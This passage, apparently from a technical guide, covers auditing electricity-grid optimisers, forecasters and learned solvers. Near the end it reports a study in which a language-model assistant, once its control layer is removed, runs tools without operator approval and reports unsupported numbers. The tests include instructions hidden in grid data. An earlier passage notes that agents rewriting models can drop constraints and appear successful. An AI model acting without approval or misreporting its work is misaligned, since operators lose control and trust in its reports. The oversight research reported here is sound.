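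AEMO also simplifies by having the software treat a plant's effect on a line as fixed if that effect is small. Otherwise, relieving the line by 1 MW could mean changing the plant's output by 20 MW, which might cost more than breaking the limit. According to AEMO's *ISF consultation of Constraint Formulation Guidelines* (2025), the threshold for optimiser control rose from 0.07 to 0.15 in December 2025. A plant with a factor of 0.10 adds 1 MW to the line's flow for every 10 MW it produces. The optimiser could adjust such a plant to relieve that line before the change, but not after it.

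### Checking plans with a separate program

A feasibility checker puts the plan's numbers into every constraint and reports any that don't hold. It can be short because it doesn't have to search for a plan. For the three-plant grid described earlier, it would check each plant's output and the balance between supply and demand, then recalculate the cost. The same program works on a plan made by a person or a learned solver, because it uses only the finished plan.

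People outside the optimiser's team should write the checker, and it should take its constraints from the inventory. If it takes them from the optimiser's own file, it will catch arithmetic errors but not a constraint missing from that file.

Whether a check catches an unworkable plan can depend on which limits it includes. Railway operators, for example, couple several units to form a longer train, and a timetable can assign enough units to every trip but in an order that the platforms don't allow. A checker that only counted units would pass this timetable, though staff couldn't carry it out. The method in *Train Unit Scheduling with Unit Ordering under Platform-Feasible Operations* (2025) accepts an assignment only after a separate step has found a workable order.

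The auditor should also run cases whose answers are known. With a forecast of 920 MW, the three-plant optimiser should leave B off, at a cost of €40,000. At 935 MW it should still leave B off, at a cost of €43,000, but at 936 MW it should start B, at a cost of €43,160. The 935 and 936 MW cases are the most useful because even a small error in a price or in the starting cost is likely to change one of the answers. At 1,350 MW, all three plants should run at full power and leave 50 MW unserved.

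Somebody has to build the test cases for a real network. Before AEMO added a new link that forms a loop between three states, it hired two consultancies to review the constraints. AEMO's *Loop Constraint Formulation Review* reports that the consultancies examined the theory and the mathematics, built benchmark models and ran comparative tests. They finished in July 2026, in time for AEMO to use their findings in its final design.

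### Lower bounds and the optimality gap

The optimality gap depends on a lower bound, a cost that no permitted plan can go below. A solver finds one by solving an easier version of the problem. In the three-plant grid with 1,050 MW of demand, it could ignore the rule that B is either on or off. The cheapest plan would then "half start" B for €2,500 to supply the 150 MW needed from it, at a total cost of €47,500. No permitted plan can cost less, because the easier problem includes every permitted plan as well as some that break the rule.

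The solver then splits the problem into two cases. The cheapest plan costs €556,000 with B off and €50,000 with B fully on. B must be either off or fully on, so €50,000 is the lowest cost. On a large problem, a solver repeats this splitting many thousands of times and discards any case whose lower bound is above the cost of the best plan found so far.

Often it has to stop before it has dealt with every case. Suppose it stops with a plan that costs €52,000, when the lower bound is €45,800:

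**gap = (52,000 − 45,800) / 52,000 = 11.9%.**

The operator is overpaying by at most €6,200, and the €52,000 plan may turn out to be the best one. Some solvers divide by the lower bound instead and would report 13.5%, so the record should contain the plan's cost and the lower bound as well as the percentage. The auditor can run the solver for longer to find out what stopping early cost. If it finds a plan for €47,000, the time limit cost at least €5,000, but if the lower bound rises to €52,000, the original plan was the best one and the limit cost nothing.

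### Certificates and what they cost

The lower bound is only as reliable as the solver that produces it. Most solvers round numbers and allow tiny violations of the constraints, and like all large programs they contain bugs. In a test on several hundred problems, *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) found that the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported a best answer nine times, on four of the problems. An exact version of the open-source solver SCIP, designed to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

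The researchers found the errors because they had the solving process write a certificate, a file of reasoning that another program can check. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a widely used certificate format simple enough that people with no expertise in solvers can write their own checker. According to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), VIPR allows only three kinds of step: adding up multiples of constraints, splitting a problem into cases that cover every possibility, and rounding a limit down when everything else in the constraint is a whole number.

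A short certificate can prove that the cheapest plan for the three-plant grid at 1,050 MW costs €50,000. If B is off, A and C can supply at most 1,000 MW, so at least 50 MW goes unserved and the cost is over €500,000. If B is on, A can supply at most 900 MW at €40 per megawatt-hour, and the rest costs at least €60 per megawatt-hour. The total is therefore at least 40 × 900 + 60 × 150 + 5,000 = €50,000. A plan with exactly that cost exists, so no plan is cheaper. A reader can confirm this without knowing how the solver found the plan.

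Large problems need far longer certificates. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exact mode that can write VIPR certificates. Of 350 runs on standard test problems that at least one version of the solver finished within two hours, the default version finished 342 and the exact mode finished 161. The exact mode was about ten times slower. Writing and checking the certificate took no longer than solving the problem. The certificate doesn't cover presolving, in which the solver simplifies the problem before solving it, so part of the reasoning remains unchecked.

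In the experiments that revealed Gurobi's errors, writing the proofs typically added 10.7% to the running time, but checking a proof typically took almost six times as long as solving the problem. For one difficult mathematical problem, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) produced 14 gigabytes of certificates, which took 1,970 seconds of computing time to check. This was possible because the problem was split into 38 parts. Earlier researchers had expected a certificate from a single run to exceed a terabyte. Checking time also depends on the checker. *PBLean* (2026) took about 200 seconds on a proof that another formally verified checker checked in under one second.

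None of these tests used an operator's daily plans, so an operator would have to measure the slowdown on its own problems. An hourly planning cycle probably leaves no time for a tenfold slowdown. It would be more practical to check every live plan for feasibility, store its gap, and produce certificates later for disputed decisions, a random sample of past decisions, and each new version of the solver.

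The word "certificate" can also mean something weaker. *KAYROS* (2026), a solver for delivery routes, issues certificates that nobody can check without rerunning the solver, and its bounds depend on the usual rounding tolerances. Its documentation states these limits and notes that finding a cheaper valid plan refutes a claim of optimality, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

Certificates are also useful for checking AI agents, which can now rewrite optimisation models to make them easier to solve. An agent that accidentally drops a constraint can appear successful because the problem does become easier. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such rewrites. It accepts a rewrite only if every valid plan in either version can be converted into a valid plan in the other with an equal or better objective value. The checker certified an agent's rewrites of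 all 240 problems in a standard collection, taking a median of 0.312 seconds, excluding the time needed to produce the certificates. In a separate test, it rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates.

An operator that lets an agent rewrite its optimiser should require a check like this for every rewrite. The check shows that the new model matches the old one, but not that the old one was right. Solver certificates have a similar limit. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that they cover only the problem written in the certificate file.

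### Limits that can be broken at a price

Suppose the cheapest plan exceeds a line's limit by 10 MWh, and the penalty for breaking the limit is €1,000 per MWh. The violation adds €10,000 to the objective, while staying within the limit would mean running a more expensive plant for an extra €12,000, so the solver breaks the limit. The solver is working correctly, and the optimality gap may well be zero. Any penalty above €1,200 per MWh would have kept the plan within the limit, so whoever set it at €1,000, perhaps years earlier, made the decision to allow this violation.

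AEMO has a rule that prevents this. In AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), the cost of a violation is:

**penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts over the limit.**

Every penalty is above the price cap, the highest price a generator may charge, so that the software uses all available generation before it breaks a limit. The factors also determine which limits give way first. These are some from the June 2024 edition:

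| Limit | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Heating of lines and transformers, with a reserve for equipment failure | 30 |
| Voltage and stability, with the same reserve | 35 |
| Meeting demand without cutting off customers | 150 |
| Limits that protect equipment after a failure | 360 |
| How fast a plant can change its output | 1,155 |

The software would normally exceed a heating limit before cutting off customers, and cut off customers before breaking a limit that protects equipment. AEMO ranks heating below stability because heating limits usually allow for much longer than the five minutes between plans.

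The ranking can reverse when several limits are violated at once. AEMO set the penalty for cutting demand at 150 times the price cap so that it would exceed the combined penalty for violating four stability limits, which is 140 times the cap. If cutting demand by 1 MW relieved five such limits by 1 MW each, the penalty for the violations would be 175 times the cap and the penalty for the power cut only 150 times, so the software would cut off customers. An auditor should test combinations of limits as well as each limit by itself.

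Penalties also change, sometimes at short notice. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reprints a notice in which AEMO announced new factors three days before they took effect. In the United States, the federal energy regulator FERC (2018) requires grid operators to publish their penalty factors for transmission lines, the circumstances in which these can set prices, and the process for changing them. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, set a $2,000 penalty for six named constraints in its day-ahead dispatch from 28 January 2026, because those constraints made a valid solution hard to reach. An auditor who reran the previous day's plan with the new penalty might get a different plan.

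A violation can also be missing from part of the record. When a plan from AEMO's software breaks a limit and the resulting price exceeds the cap, the software relaxes the limit by the size of the violation plus 0.01 MW and runs again to remove the penalty from the price. The plan then satisfies every constraint in the second run, so the auditor needs both runs, or at least AEMO's separate record of how far the plan exceeded each limit.

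### Binding constraints and shadow prices

An optimiser is often easier to interpret than a forecaster, because usually only a few constraints shape the plan. A constraint is binding if the plan has reached the limit it sets. Its shadow price is how much the total cost would fall if that limit were one unit looser. In the two-station grid described earlier, meeting demand of 650 MW takes all 600 MW of station A, at $20 per megawatt-hour, and 50 MW of station B, at $50. One more megawatt from A would replace one from B, so A's limit has a shadow price of $30. B's limit of 500 MW isn't binding, so its shadow price is zero.

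An operator can see which line or plant is making the plan expensive from a list of binding constraints and their shadow prices. AEMO records these figures for each constraint. But once a plan breaks a limit, the shadow price no longer shows what it would cost to relieve the line. PJM (2023) explains in a draft manual that the penalty factor then sets the price. ERCOT also caps shadow prices, and under its *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) the caps can directly determine what the market pays. A shadow price that stays exactly at the cap for hours is therefore a reason to check for a violation.

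Shadow prices also fail to explain yes-or-no decisions. With a forecast of 920 MW, the three-plant optimiser leaves B off and gets the last 20 MW from C at €200 per MWh. B produces power for €60 per MWh, so using it for those 20 MWh would save €140 per MWh, or €2,800 in total, but it costs €5,000 to start. Because C supplies the last 20 MW, the shadow price of demand is €200 per MWh, and comparing that with B's €60 would wrongly suggest that B should be running.

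At 1,050 MW the shadow price is misleading in the other direction. It makes starting B look like a loss of €5,000, although the plan would have cost €506,000 more without B. B is now running below full power, so one more megawatt-hour costs €60. At that price B earns €9,000 for its 150 MWh, which only covers its fuel.

A shadow price measures the effect of a small change while every plant stays on or off as planned. It can't explain the decision whether to start B, because starting B adds a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how much B then produces. The auditor can explain that decision by running the optimiser twice, once with B forced on and once with B forced off, and comparing the total costs. At 920 MW, the total is €42,200 with B on and €40,000 with B off, so leaving B off saves €2,200.

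The comparison has to cover every hour that the decision affects, because many plants must stay on for a minimum time once started and off for a minimum time once stopped (*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, 2026). A plant that looks wasteful at 16:00 may be running because the grid needs it at 18:00.

Markets face the same difficulty, since a price of €60 would leave B's owner €5,000 short. Grid operators often cover such losses with separate payments, called uplift. FERC requires US operators to report uplift every month, by zone and by plant. When an operator orders a plant to run, it must also report the plant's size, location and start time, and the reason for the order. An auditor can use these reports to find the starts that market prices don't explain.

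### When no plan exists, or someone wanted a different one

Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint. Suppose the forecast is 1,350 MW, and the three-plant operator forbids power cuts and requires A to produce at least 200 MW. A conflict set is more useful for fixing the problem than a message that it is infeasible. A conflict set is a group of constraints that can't all hold together, but removing any one of them would make the rest possible.

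*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes one way to find it, which is to delete constraints one at a time and test what remains. Removing A's minimum output still leaves no feasible plan, so that constraint stays out. Removing C's limit makes a plan possible, because C could then produce 150 MW, so that constraint goes back in. The constraints left at the end are the three capacity limits and the demand. From these, the operator can see that capacity is 50 MW short of demand and that A's minimum output is not the cause. A large problem can contain several separate conflicts, so there may still be no feasible plan after the operator fixes one.

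An auditor can also use conflict sets to find out why the optimiser didn't choose another plan. To explain why B stayed off at 920 MW, the auditor adds the constraints that B must run and that the total cost may not exceed €40,000. No plan meets all the constraints, and the conflict set shows which costs and limits rule one out. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) turns conflict sets into diagrams, and *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* uses language models to help explain real plans. A language model can describe a conflict wrongly, so the auditor should keep the conflict set and check the explanation against it.

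People affected by a plan may care more about what would have changed it. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a district that wants to know why it didn't get a new facility. The answer might be that it would have got one with a 10% larger population. Similarly, the plan for plant B would have changed if the forecast had been above 935.7 MW, or if B's starting cost had been below €2,800. Both explanations are correct, but the second is more useful to B's owner, who can't change the forecast.

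At exactly 935.7 MW, starting B and leaving it off cost the same. Researchers call a change "weak" if it makes the desired plan one of the best, and "strong" if it means every best plan has the desired feature. A company that cuts its costs based on a weak explanation may still not be chosen, because the optimiser can pick another plan that is equally good.

These explanations are hard to calculate for large problems because each possible change creates a new optimisation problem. *Decision-Tree Surrogates* offers a fast approximate method, but it may miss the smallest change. The auditor can easily test any answer it gives by rerunning the optimiser with the changed data.

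### Tracing failures in the records

Engineers may have removed missing constraints deliberately. A grid has thousands of line limits, and *Vertex-Guided Redundant Constraints Identification for Unit Commitment* (2025) notes that many of them don't affect the plan at a given level of demand, so leaving them out saves time. But demand can differ from the forecast, and *Efficient Unit Commitment Constraint Screening under Uncertainty* (2024) found that some screening methods can remove limits that the resulting plan then violates. A more cautious method, which allowed for a range of demand, caused no violations in the tests, but it kept more constraints and the planning problem took longer to solve. An operator that removes constraints for speed should check the finished plan against the full list.

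If the operator has no rule for ties, the solver's internal settings may determine which of two equally cheap plants runs and gets paid. Near-ties have the same effect. If the operator accepts a gap of 0.1% on a plan that costs €10 million, two plans whose costs differ by up to €10,000 can both be acceptable. That difference is small for the grid, but the choice of plan may matter a great deal to the owner of a plant that only one of them uses. To see how much the plan could have varied, the auditor can find the highest and lowest output each plant could have had at the same total cost.

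| Failure | What the records show | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The plan passes every check, but staff often correct it by hand or meters show an overload. Costs and solving time may have dropped suddenly after an update | Check the plan against the full list of rules |
| Simplified physics | The constraint holds in the plan, but measured flows or voltages go past the limit in similar conditions each time | Run the plan through a detailed simulation of the grid |
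| Stale equipment data | The limit in the constraint differs from the equipment's current rating, or is older than the last engineering work | Trace the number back to the equipment |
| Several equally good plans | A replay gives a different plan at the same cost | Find the range of outputs possible at that cost |
| Time limit | The solver's status is "time limit" instead of "optimal", and the gap is larger than usual | Rerun with more time |
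| Limit broken at a price | The record shows a violation above zero, with a shadow price equal to the penalty | Raise the penalty and see whether the plan changes |

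## Auditing systems whose forecasting and decision parts are merged

The checks on forecasters and optimisers assume that one program passes a forecast to the other, and that the forecast predicts the quantity named in its label. Three newer designs weaken that assumption. In decision-focused learning, engineers train the forecaster to lower the cost of the resulting plan instead of the forecast error. A learned solver is a model that replaces the optimiser and imitates its answers. In the third, a language model chooses which forecasting and planning tools to run and reports the results to the operator.

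### Training a forecaster on the cost of its plans

Decision-focused learning keeps both programs but changes what counts as a mistake during training. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure the mistake as

**decision loss = true cost of the plan chosen from the forecast − lowest true cost.**

Decision loss is regret used as a training target. Suppose two routes actually take 10 and 12 minutes. Forecasts of 20 and 25 minutes are wrong by 11.5 minutes on average, but the optimiser still chooses the faster route, so the decision loss is zero. If the forecasts are 11.5 and 11 minutes, the average error is only 1.25 minutes, but the optimiser chooses the slower route and the decision loss is 2 minutes.

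An auditor who compared average errors would reject the forecaster whose forecasts lead to the correct choice. But those forecasts are unsafe to use for other decisions. If a train covers the same trip in 15 minutes, a traveller who believes the 20-minute forecast for the road will take the train and arrive 5 minutes later than by road. The decision loss also doesn't fix the scale of the forecasts. Multiplying both by 100 leads to the same route and the same loss, so a reader can't assume that the forecasts are in minutes.

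Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same effect by fitting straight lines to 20 artificial observations of two routes. The lines with the smallest squared error followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so choosing a route from them gave the slower one over a range of conditions. The lines fitted to the decision loss did not resemble the data, but choosing from them gave the right route every time.

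The decision loss is hard to train on directly. Training normally changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If the second route's forecast is 11 minutes, the loss is 2 when the first route's forecast is above 11 and zero when it is below. Almost every small step therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so there is usually no direction for the next step.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with an approximation called SPO+, which has a usable slope. If *c* is the true costs, *f* the forecast costs and *x*\* the best plan for the true costs, then:

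**SPO+ loss = the highest value of (*c* − 2*f*)·*x* for any permitted plan *x*, plus 2*f*·*x*\* − *c*·*x*\*.**

For the two routes, this simplifies to 2 − 2 × (second forecast − first forecast), or zero if the result is negative. The forecasts of 11.5 and 11 score 3, and those of 20 and 25 score zero. Forecasts of 11 and 11.5 lead to the right route but still score 1, because SPO+ reaches zero only when the first forecast is at least a minute shorter than the second, which is half the real difference. Until then, any increase in the second forecast relative to the first lowers the score. SPO+ is never smaller than the decision loss, so a score of zero guarantees a correct decision.

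In practice the score rarely reaches zero on every example. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising the average SPO+ loss also minimises the average decision loss if costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean and the distribution is fully known. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) later bounded the excess decision loss that remains when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. The symmetry assumption is doubtful for electricity prices, which tend to spike upwards more than downwards. An auditor should measure the decision loss itself on later data.

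### Training through the optimiser

SPO+ is for forecasts of costs. Demand usually enters through a constraint, and engineers then often use an optimisation layer, which makes the solver part of the training process. The forecaster produces a forecast, the solver turns it into a plan, and the program calculates what that plan would have cost given what actually happened. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each of the forecaster's internal weights:

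**effect of a weight on cost = effect of the plan on cost × effect of the forecast on the plan × effect of the weight on the forecast.**

The middle term is the new one. In the two-station grid, station A is at its limit of 600 MW when the forecast is 650 MW, so raising the forecast by 1 MW adds 1 MW to station B and nothing to A. For larger problems, the software finds these effects by differentiating the equations that the best plan satisfies.

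The method works badly when the plan changes abruptly at a threshold. Raising the forecast from 640 to 650 MW does not affect whether B starts, but crossing 600 MW reverses the decision. Researchers therefore usually leave out such yes-or-no choices, although they are among the most expensive decisions a grid operator makes.

### What the experiments found

The best-known early test, *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017), scheduled electricity generation for the next 24 hours, using seven years of grid data for training and 1.75 years for testing. A shortage cost 100 times as much as the same amount of excess, and generation could change by only a limited amount from one hour to the next. A forecaster trained to reduce the cost of the resulting schedule scored 38.6% better on that cost than one trained for accuracy, and 8.6% better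 than a simpler method that gave expensive past errors more weight. By these figures, the simpler method achieved about 85% of the improvement, although its results varied widely. In a second task, charging and discharging a battery, the improvements were not statistically significant.

Savings in recent results range from small to very large. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small grid in Milan with solar panels, a battery and car charging. The operator had to commit to the battery's schedule a day ahead. The simulation covered 64 test days, first with a 40 kW connection to the main grid and then with an 18 kW one.

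| | 40 kW connection | 18 kW connection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, forecasters trained for accuracy | €1,887 | €2,859 |
| Cost, forecasters trained on the decision | €1,815 | €1,984 |
| Cost with perfect forecasts | €1,755 | €1,772 |
| Unmet demand, trained for accuracy | 20.4 kWh | 279.4 kWh |
| Unmet demand, trained on the decision | 0 kWh | 33.5 kWh |
| Days on which decision training was cheaper | 24 of 64 | 46 of 64 |

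Decision-focused training lowered costs by 3.8% with the larger connection and 30.6% with the smaller one, even though all its forecasts were less accurate. The larger connection could usually supply any demand the forecasters had missed. With the smaller one, underestimates led to unmet demand, which carried a penalty of €4 per kilowatt-hour, about 17 times the average purchase price. The forecasters learned to overestimate demand at critical times, which meant the battery was ready. At 40 kW this was cheaper on only 24 of the 64 days, so the saving came from avoiding a few expensive days.

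On larger grids the gains have been smaller. Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, found savings of 2.82% on a four-zone model of Germany and 3.31% to 5.19% on a nine-country European model. In the German test, the forecaster trained on cost had an 18.5% worse accuracy score. The tests covered planning one hour at a time and left out decisions about starting plants. Manoharan also cites a study that found savings of 0.80% to 2.02% on a test grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect.

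Training has been hard to scale to large grids because it has to solve the planning problem repeatedly. None of the earlier studies listed in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) used a network with more than 14 buses. Xu and Teng reached 118 buses over a 24-hour horizon, and cut the time for one pass through the training data from 38.65 to 9.55 minutes. Their method still works only on problems without yes-or-no choices, and real grids can have far more than 118 buses.

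### How much of the saving requires merging

The case for merging the forecasting and decision parts is strong. What customers pay depends on the plan, not directly on forecast accuracy. Every forecaster makes errors, and training on cost reduces the ones that make plans more expensive. With the 18 kW connection in Milan, two forecasters that were each reasonably accurate on their own led to costs 61% above the best possible, and decision-focused training cut that excess to 12%.

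But Saleptsis and colleagues trained the forecasting models in the comparison to treat overestimates and underestimates alike, then gave the forecasts to the planner without any safety margin. A careful operator with separate programs would have planned for a high quantile of demand or kept some of the battery in reserve. The experiment tested neither approach, so it can't show how much of the 30.6% an openly chosen margin would have saved.

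Manoharan's comparison has a milder version of this problem. Both forecasters fed a rule that planned on expected wind and solar output minus one standard deviation, regardless of the cost of a shortage. Training on cost could compensate for a badly sized margin by changing the forecast or its stated uncertainty. Training on accuracy could not, though an engineer could have changed the margin by hand.

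An operator may be able to keep most of the saving without giving up so much accuracy. In one exploratory run, Manoharan trained a forecaster on cost and added a growing penalty for inaccuracy. The accuracy score improved by 12%, while the cost changed by less than 0.1%. If this holds up elsewhere, there is little reason to accept forecasts that are useless for every other purpose. Before approving a merged design, an auditor should therefore ask for it to be compared with separate programs that use a tuned margin, and with a forecaster trained on both cost and accuracy.

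### Auditing a decision-focused forecaster

The checks on the optimiser still work because an ordinary solver produces every plan. An auditor can test each constraint, read the optimality gap and replay a decision from the stored forecast. As Donti and colleagues point out, limits that don't depend on the forecast hold however strange it is. But the plan balances supply against forecast demand, which training may have pushed away from the expected value by design.

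The auditor can still trace the forecaster's data, check for information that arrived after the forecast would have been made, and insist on tests over later periods. But the auditor can no longer pass or fail the forecaster on ordinary error scores and calibration, and has to compare the cost of the resulting plans on later data instead. Days with tight constraints should be reported separately, because if most of the saving comes from a few such days, a mild test year will show almost no saving.

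The operator should also run a second forecaster, trained on the same data but for accuracy. The difference between the two forecasts shows roughly how much margin the decision-focused training has built in. If the accurate forecaster predicts 920 MW and the decision-focused one predicts 990 MW, a planner who mistakes 990 MW for the expected demand and adds a further 8% will prepare for 1,069 MW. The second forecaster is needed because decision-focused training, unlike a manual adjustment, leaves no original forecast to store for comparison.

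Changing a constraint or penalty now makes the forecaster out of date as well as the plan. In the Milan simulation, with the same panels and weather, the solar forecaster trained for a 40 kW connection had an average error of 0.495 kW, while the one trained for 18 kW had an average error of 0.738 kW. If the operator upgraded the connection, the old forecaster would still allow for a shortage that had become unlikely. The interface record therefore needs to list the constraints and penalties used in training and those used for the plan, and any difference should trigger a new test. The record should also name the one decision the forecast is for, so that nobody reuses it for maintenance planning or publishes it as expected demand.

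### Guarantees that hold for any forecast

A more ambitious argument against separate checks is that nobody needs to test the forecaster if the decision rule limits the damage from any forecast. Researchers have proved such limits for many problems, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. Consistency is how close the result comes to the best possible when the prediction is exact, robustness is the worst ratio between the result and the best possible for any prediction, and smoothness is how the result worsens as the prediction error grows.

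One example is a choice between renting and buying. Suppose a grid operator needs a mobile generator for an unknown number of days and can rent one for €1,000 a day or buy one for €10,000. If the forecast is ten days or more, the operator rents for four days and buys on the fifth. If the forecast is shorter, it keeps renting and buys only on day 20.

- If the forecast is right, the operator pays at most €14,000 where the best choice would have cost €10,000, a ratio of 1.4.
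- If it forecasts a long need and the need lasts only five days, it pays €14,000 instead of €5,000, a ratio of 2.8.
- If it forecasts a short need and the need lasts 20 days or more, it pays €29,000 instead of €10,000, a ratio of 2.9.

Under the rule, the operator never pays more than 2.9 times the lowest cost, however bad the forecast. An operator that ignored forecasts and always bought on day ten would never pay more than 1.9 times the lowest cost, so following the rule risks a higher cost when forecasts are bad in return for a lower one when they are good.

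This guarantee holds even if the forecaster is completely opaque, but it is weak by the standards of infrastructure, where a bill of 2.9 times the minimum would be unacceptable. The bounds apply to cost and don't show that a line stays within its limit. Each new problem also needs its own proof. Zhao and colleagues note that the proofs usually leave out retraining, effects between components, and the resources needed to make predictions, so an operator can't simply combine the guarantees of two programs.

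The argument also leaves more need for separation than it first appears to. To confirm that the operator followed the generator rule, an auditor has to know what the forecast was and on which day the operator bought. The guarantee makes it less important to trust the forecaster, but the auditor still needs the record of what passed between the two parts as much as before.

### Learned solvers and the repair of their answers

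A learned solver keeps the forecast separate but replaces the optimiser with a trained model. Engineers run an exact optimiser on many past or invented cases, then train the model on the results to go straight from a forecast to a plan. They do this for speed, especially in power flow, the calculation of how electricity divides among the lines of a grid. An operator checking a plan against thousands of possible failures may not have time to run an exact solver on each.

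Experiments with networks that choose decisions directly give reasons for caution. Donti and colleagues tried one on their generator schedule. It could not adequately learn the limits on how fast generation may change, and it performed poorly even when they ignored its violations of those limits. *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) attributes a similar result to the large amount of data such a network needs to rediscover the problem's structure. These networks had a harder task than a learned solver because they also had to learn forecasting. But Xu and Teng warn that models trained to stand in for an optimiser need extra data too and may not work in unfamiliar operating conditions.

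Engineers can repair an answer that breaks a limit. In the two-station grid, A produces up to 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and B up to 500 MW at $50, plus $3,000 to start. With a forecast of 650 MW, suppose the learned solver returns 612 MW from A and 35 MW from B. A is 12 MW over its limit and the total is 3 MW short. Engineers could use the nearest plan that satisfies every constraint, which is 600 MW from A and 50 MW from B. They could also cut the model's figure for A to its 600 MW limit and have B supply the remaining demand. Both repairs happen to give the best plan here, which costs $17,500.

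A repaired plan can still cost more than necessary. If the learned solver returns 540 and 105 MW, the nearest permitted plan is 542.5 and 107.5 MW. That plan passes every feasibility check but costs $19,225, which is $1,725 too much. Repair is harder on a real network because moving production from one station to another changes the flow on many lines, so correcting one overload can cause another. The repair program may need several rounds, and the operator needs an exact solver to fall back on if the program fails.

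A learned solver doesn't produce an optimality gap, but an auditor can sometimes construct one. Engineers can train the model to suggest shadow prices as well as a plan. Suppose it suggests $45 for demand and $25 for A's limit, when the correct values are $50 and $30. For any plan that meets demand of 650 MW, the running cost is

**20A + 50B = 45 × 650 − 25A + 5B.**

A can't exceed 600 MW and B can't be negative, so the running cost is at least 29,250 − 15,000 = $14,250. A can't supply 650 MW alone, so B has to start, and the cost of starting it raises the lower bound to $17,250. The repaired plan is therefore at most $1,975 too expensive. The auditor didn't have to trust the suggested prices, since bad ones would only have given a looser bound. The method works best when costs and constraints are linear. With many start decisions or the full physics of alternating current, the bound may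 be too loose to be useful.

### Proving the worst case

Checking every finished plan protects the grid, but it doesn't show in advance how often the learned solver will need repair or how badly it can fail. Worst-case verification shows how badly the solver can fail across a whole range of forecasts. In a common type of neural network, each unit passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Fixing which units pass on their input turns the whole network into a linear formula, whose highest value is easy to find.

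Take a tiny learned solver with a single unit, which sets station A's output for a forecast *f* to

***f* − 0.98 × (*f* − 600), with the second term counting only when *f* is above 600.**

With the unit off, A produces exactly the forecast, which is at most 600 MW, so there is no violation. With the unit on, A produces 588 + 0.02*f*, which rises steadily to 610 MW at 1,100 MW, the most the grid can supply. These two cases cover every possible forecast, so the worst violation is 10 MW. An engineer who tested thousands of ordinary evenings with demand up to 700 MW would never have seen a violation of more than 2 MW.

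The number of cases limits this method. A neural network with 20 units has about a million on-off combinations, and one with 50 units has more than a million billion. Verification programs can discard most of them without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly. Each limit also needs its own search, and a grid with 1,000 lines has 2,000 flow limits, one for each direction on each line. Alternating-current physics makes every search harder because the equations are no longer linear. A supplier's proof for a small test grid is therefore poor evidence about a national one, and the auditor should ask for the number of buses, the size of the neural network, the range of forecasts and the exact limits that the proof covered. Retraining the model or adding a line to the grid invalidates the proof.

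Every check on the forecaster still applies in this design, because the forecast keeps its ordinary meaning. The feasibility check on each plan also still applies. To replace the solver's optimality gap and certificates, the operator should calculate a lower bound where it can, rerun a random sample of plans with an exact solver, and switch to that solver whenever the forecast or the state of the grid falls outside the verified range. It should also store each answer before and after repair, because growing repairs are an early sign that the grid no longer resembles the cases the model was trained on.

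### Language models that coordinate the tools

A language model that only chooses which programs to run can leave both the forecaster and the optimiser intact, but it may run the wrong program, act without permission or misreport a result. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant that deals with these risks outside the language model. The paper tests the assistant on a computer model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines.

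The operator types a question, and the language model replies with a request to run one of nine approved tools. A separate control program checks the tool's name and the details of the request, and stops the process after a fixed number of steps. Three of the tools, which start forecasts or simulate the loss of a line, need the operator's approval. Each approval works once, expires after five minutes by default, and covers only the exact request the operator saw.

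The language model can't alter the numbers that tools produce. The control program gives each tool result a label, such as F1 for the highest load. The language model must use these labels instead of numbers in its answer, and the control program replaces them with the stored values, units and times. If the language model writes a number, the control program withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results. Every answer ends with the name of the tool that ran and the details of the request, so an operator can see where a figure came from.

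Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. The tasks included attacks such as instructions hidden in the grid data. The control program never let an unapproved tool run, exceeded the step limit, acted without a required approval or showed an unsupported number. When they removed the control program and kept the same language model, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval, and only 39.2% of the answers had support for every number. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

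The remaining errors matter more to an auditor. In a longer test, one of the models chose the right tool and details in 96.5% of routine runs. In the 11 failures it asked for the wrong data, such as the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast, the generation forecast instead of the load forecast, or figures for the neighbouring day. Every number it reported was genuine, but was not the one requested. In three other runs it proposed simulating the loss of one line when the operator had asked for two. The control program correctly held these requests for approval, but a hurried operator could easily have approved them.

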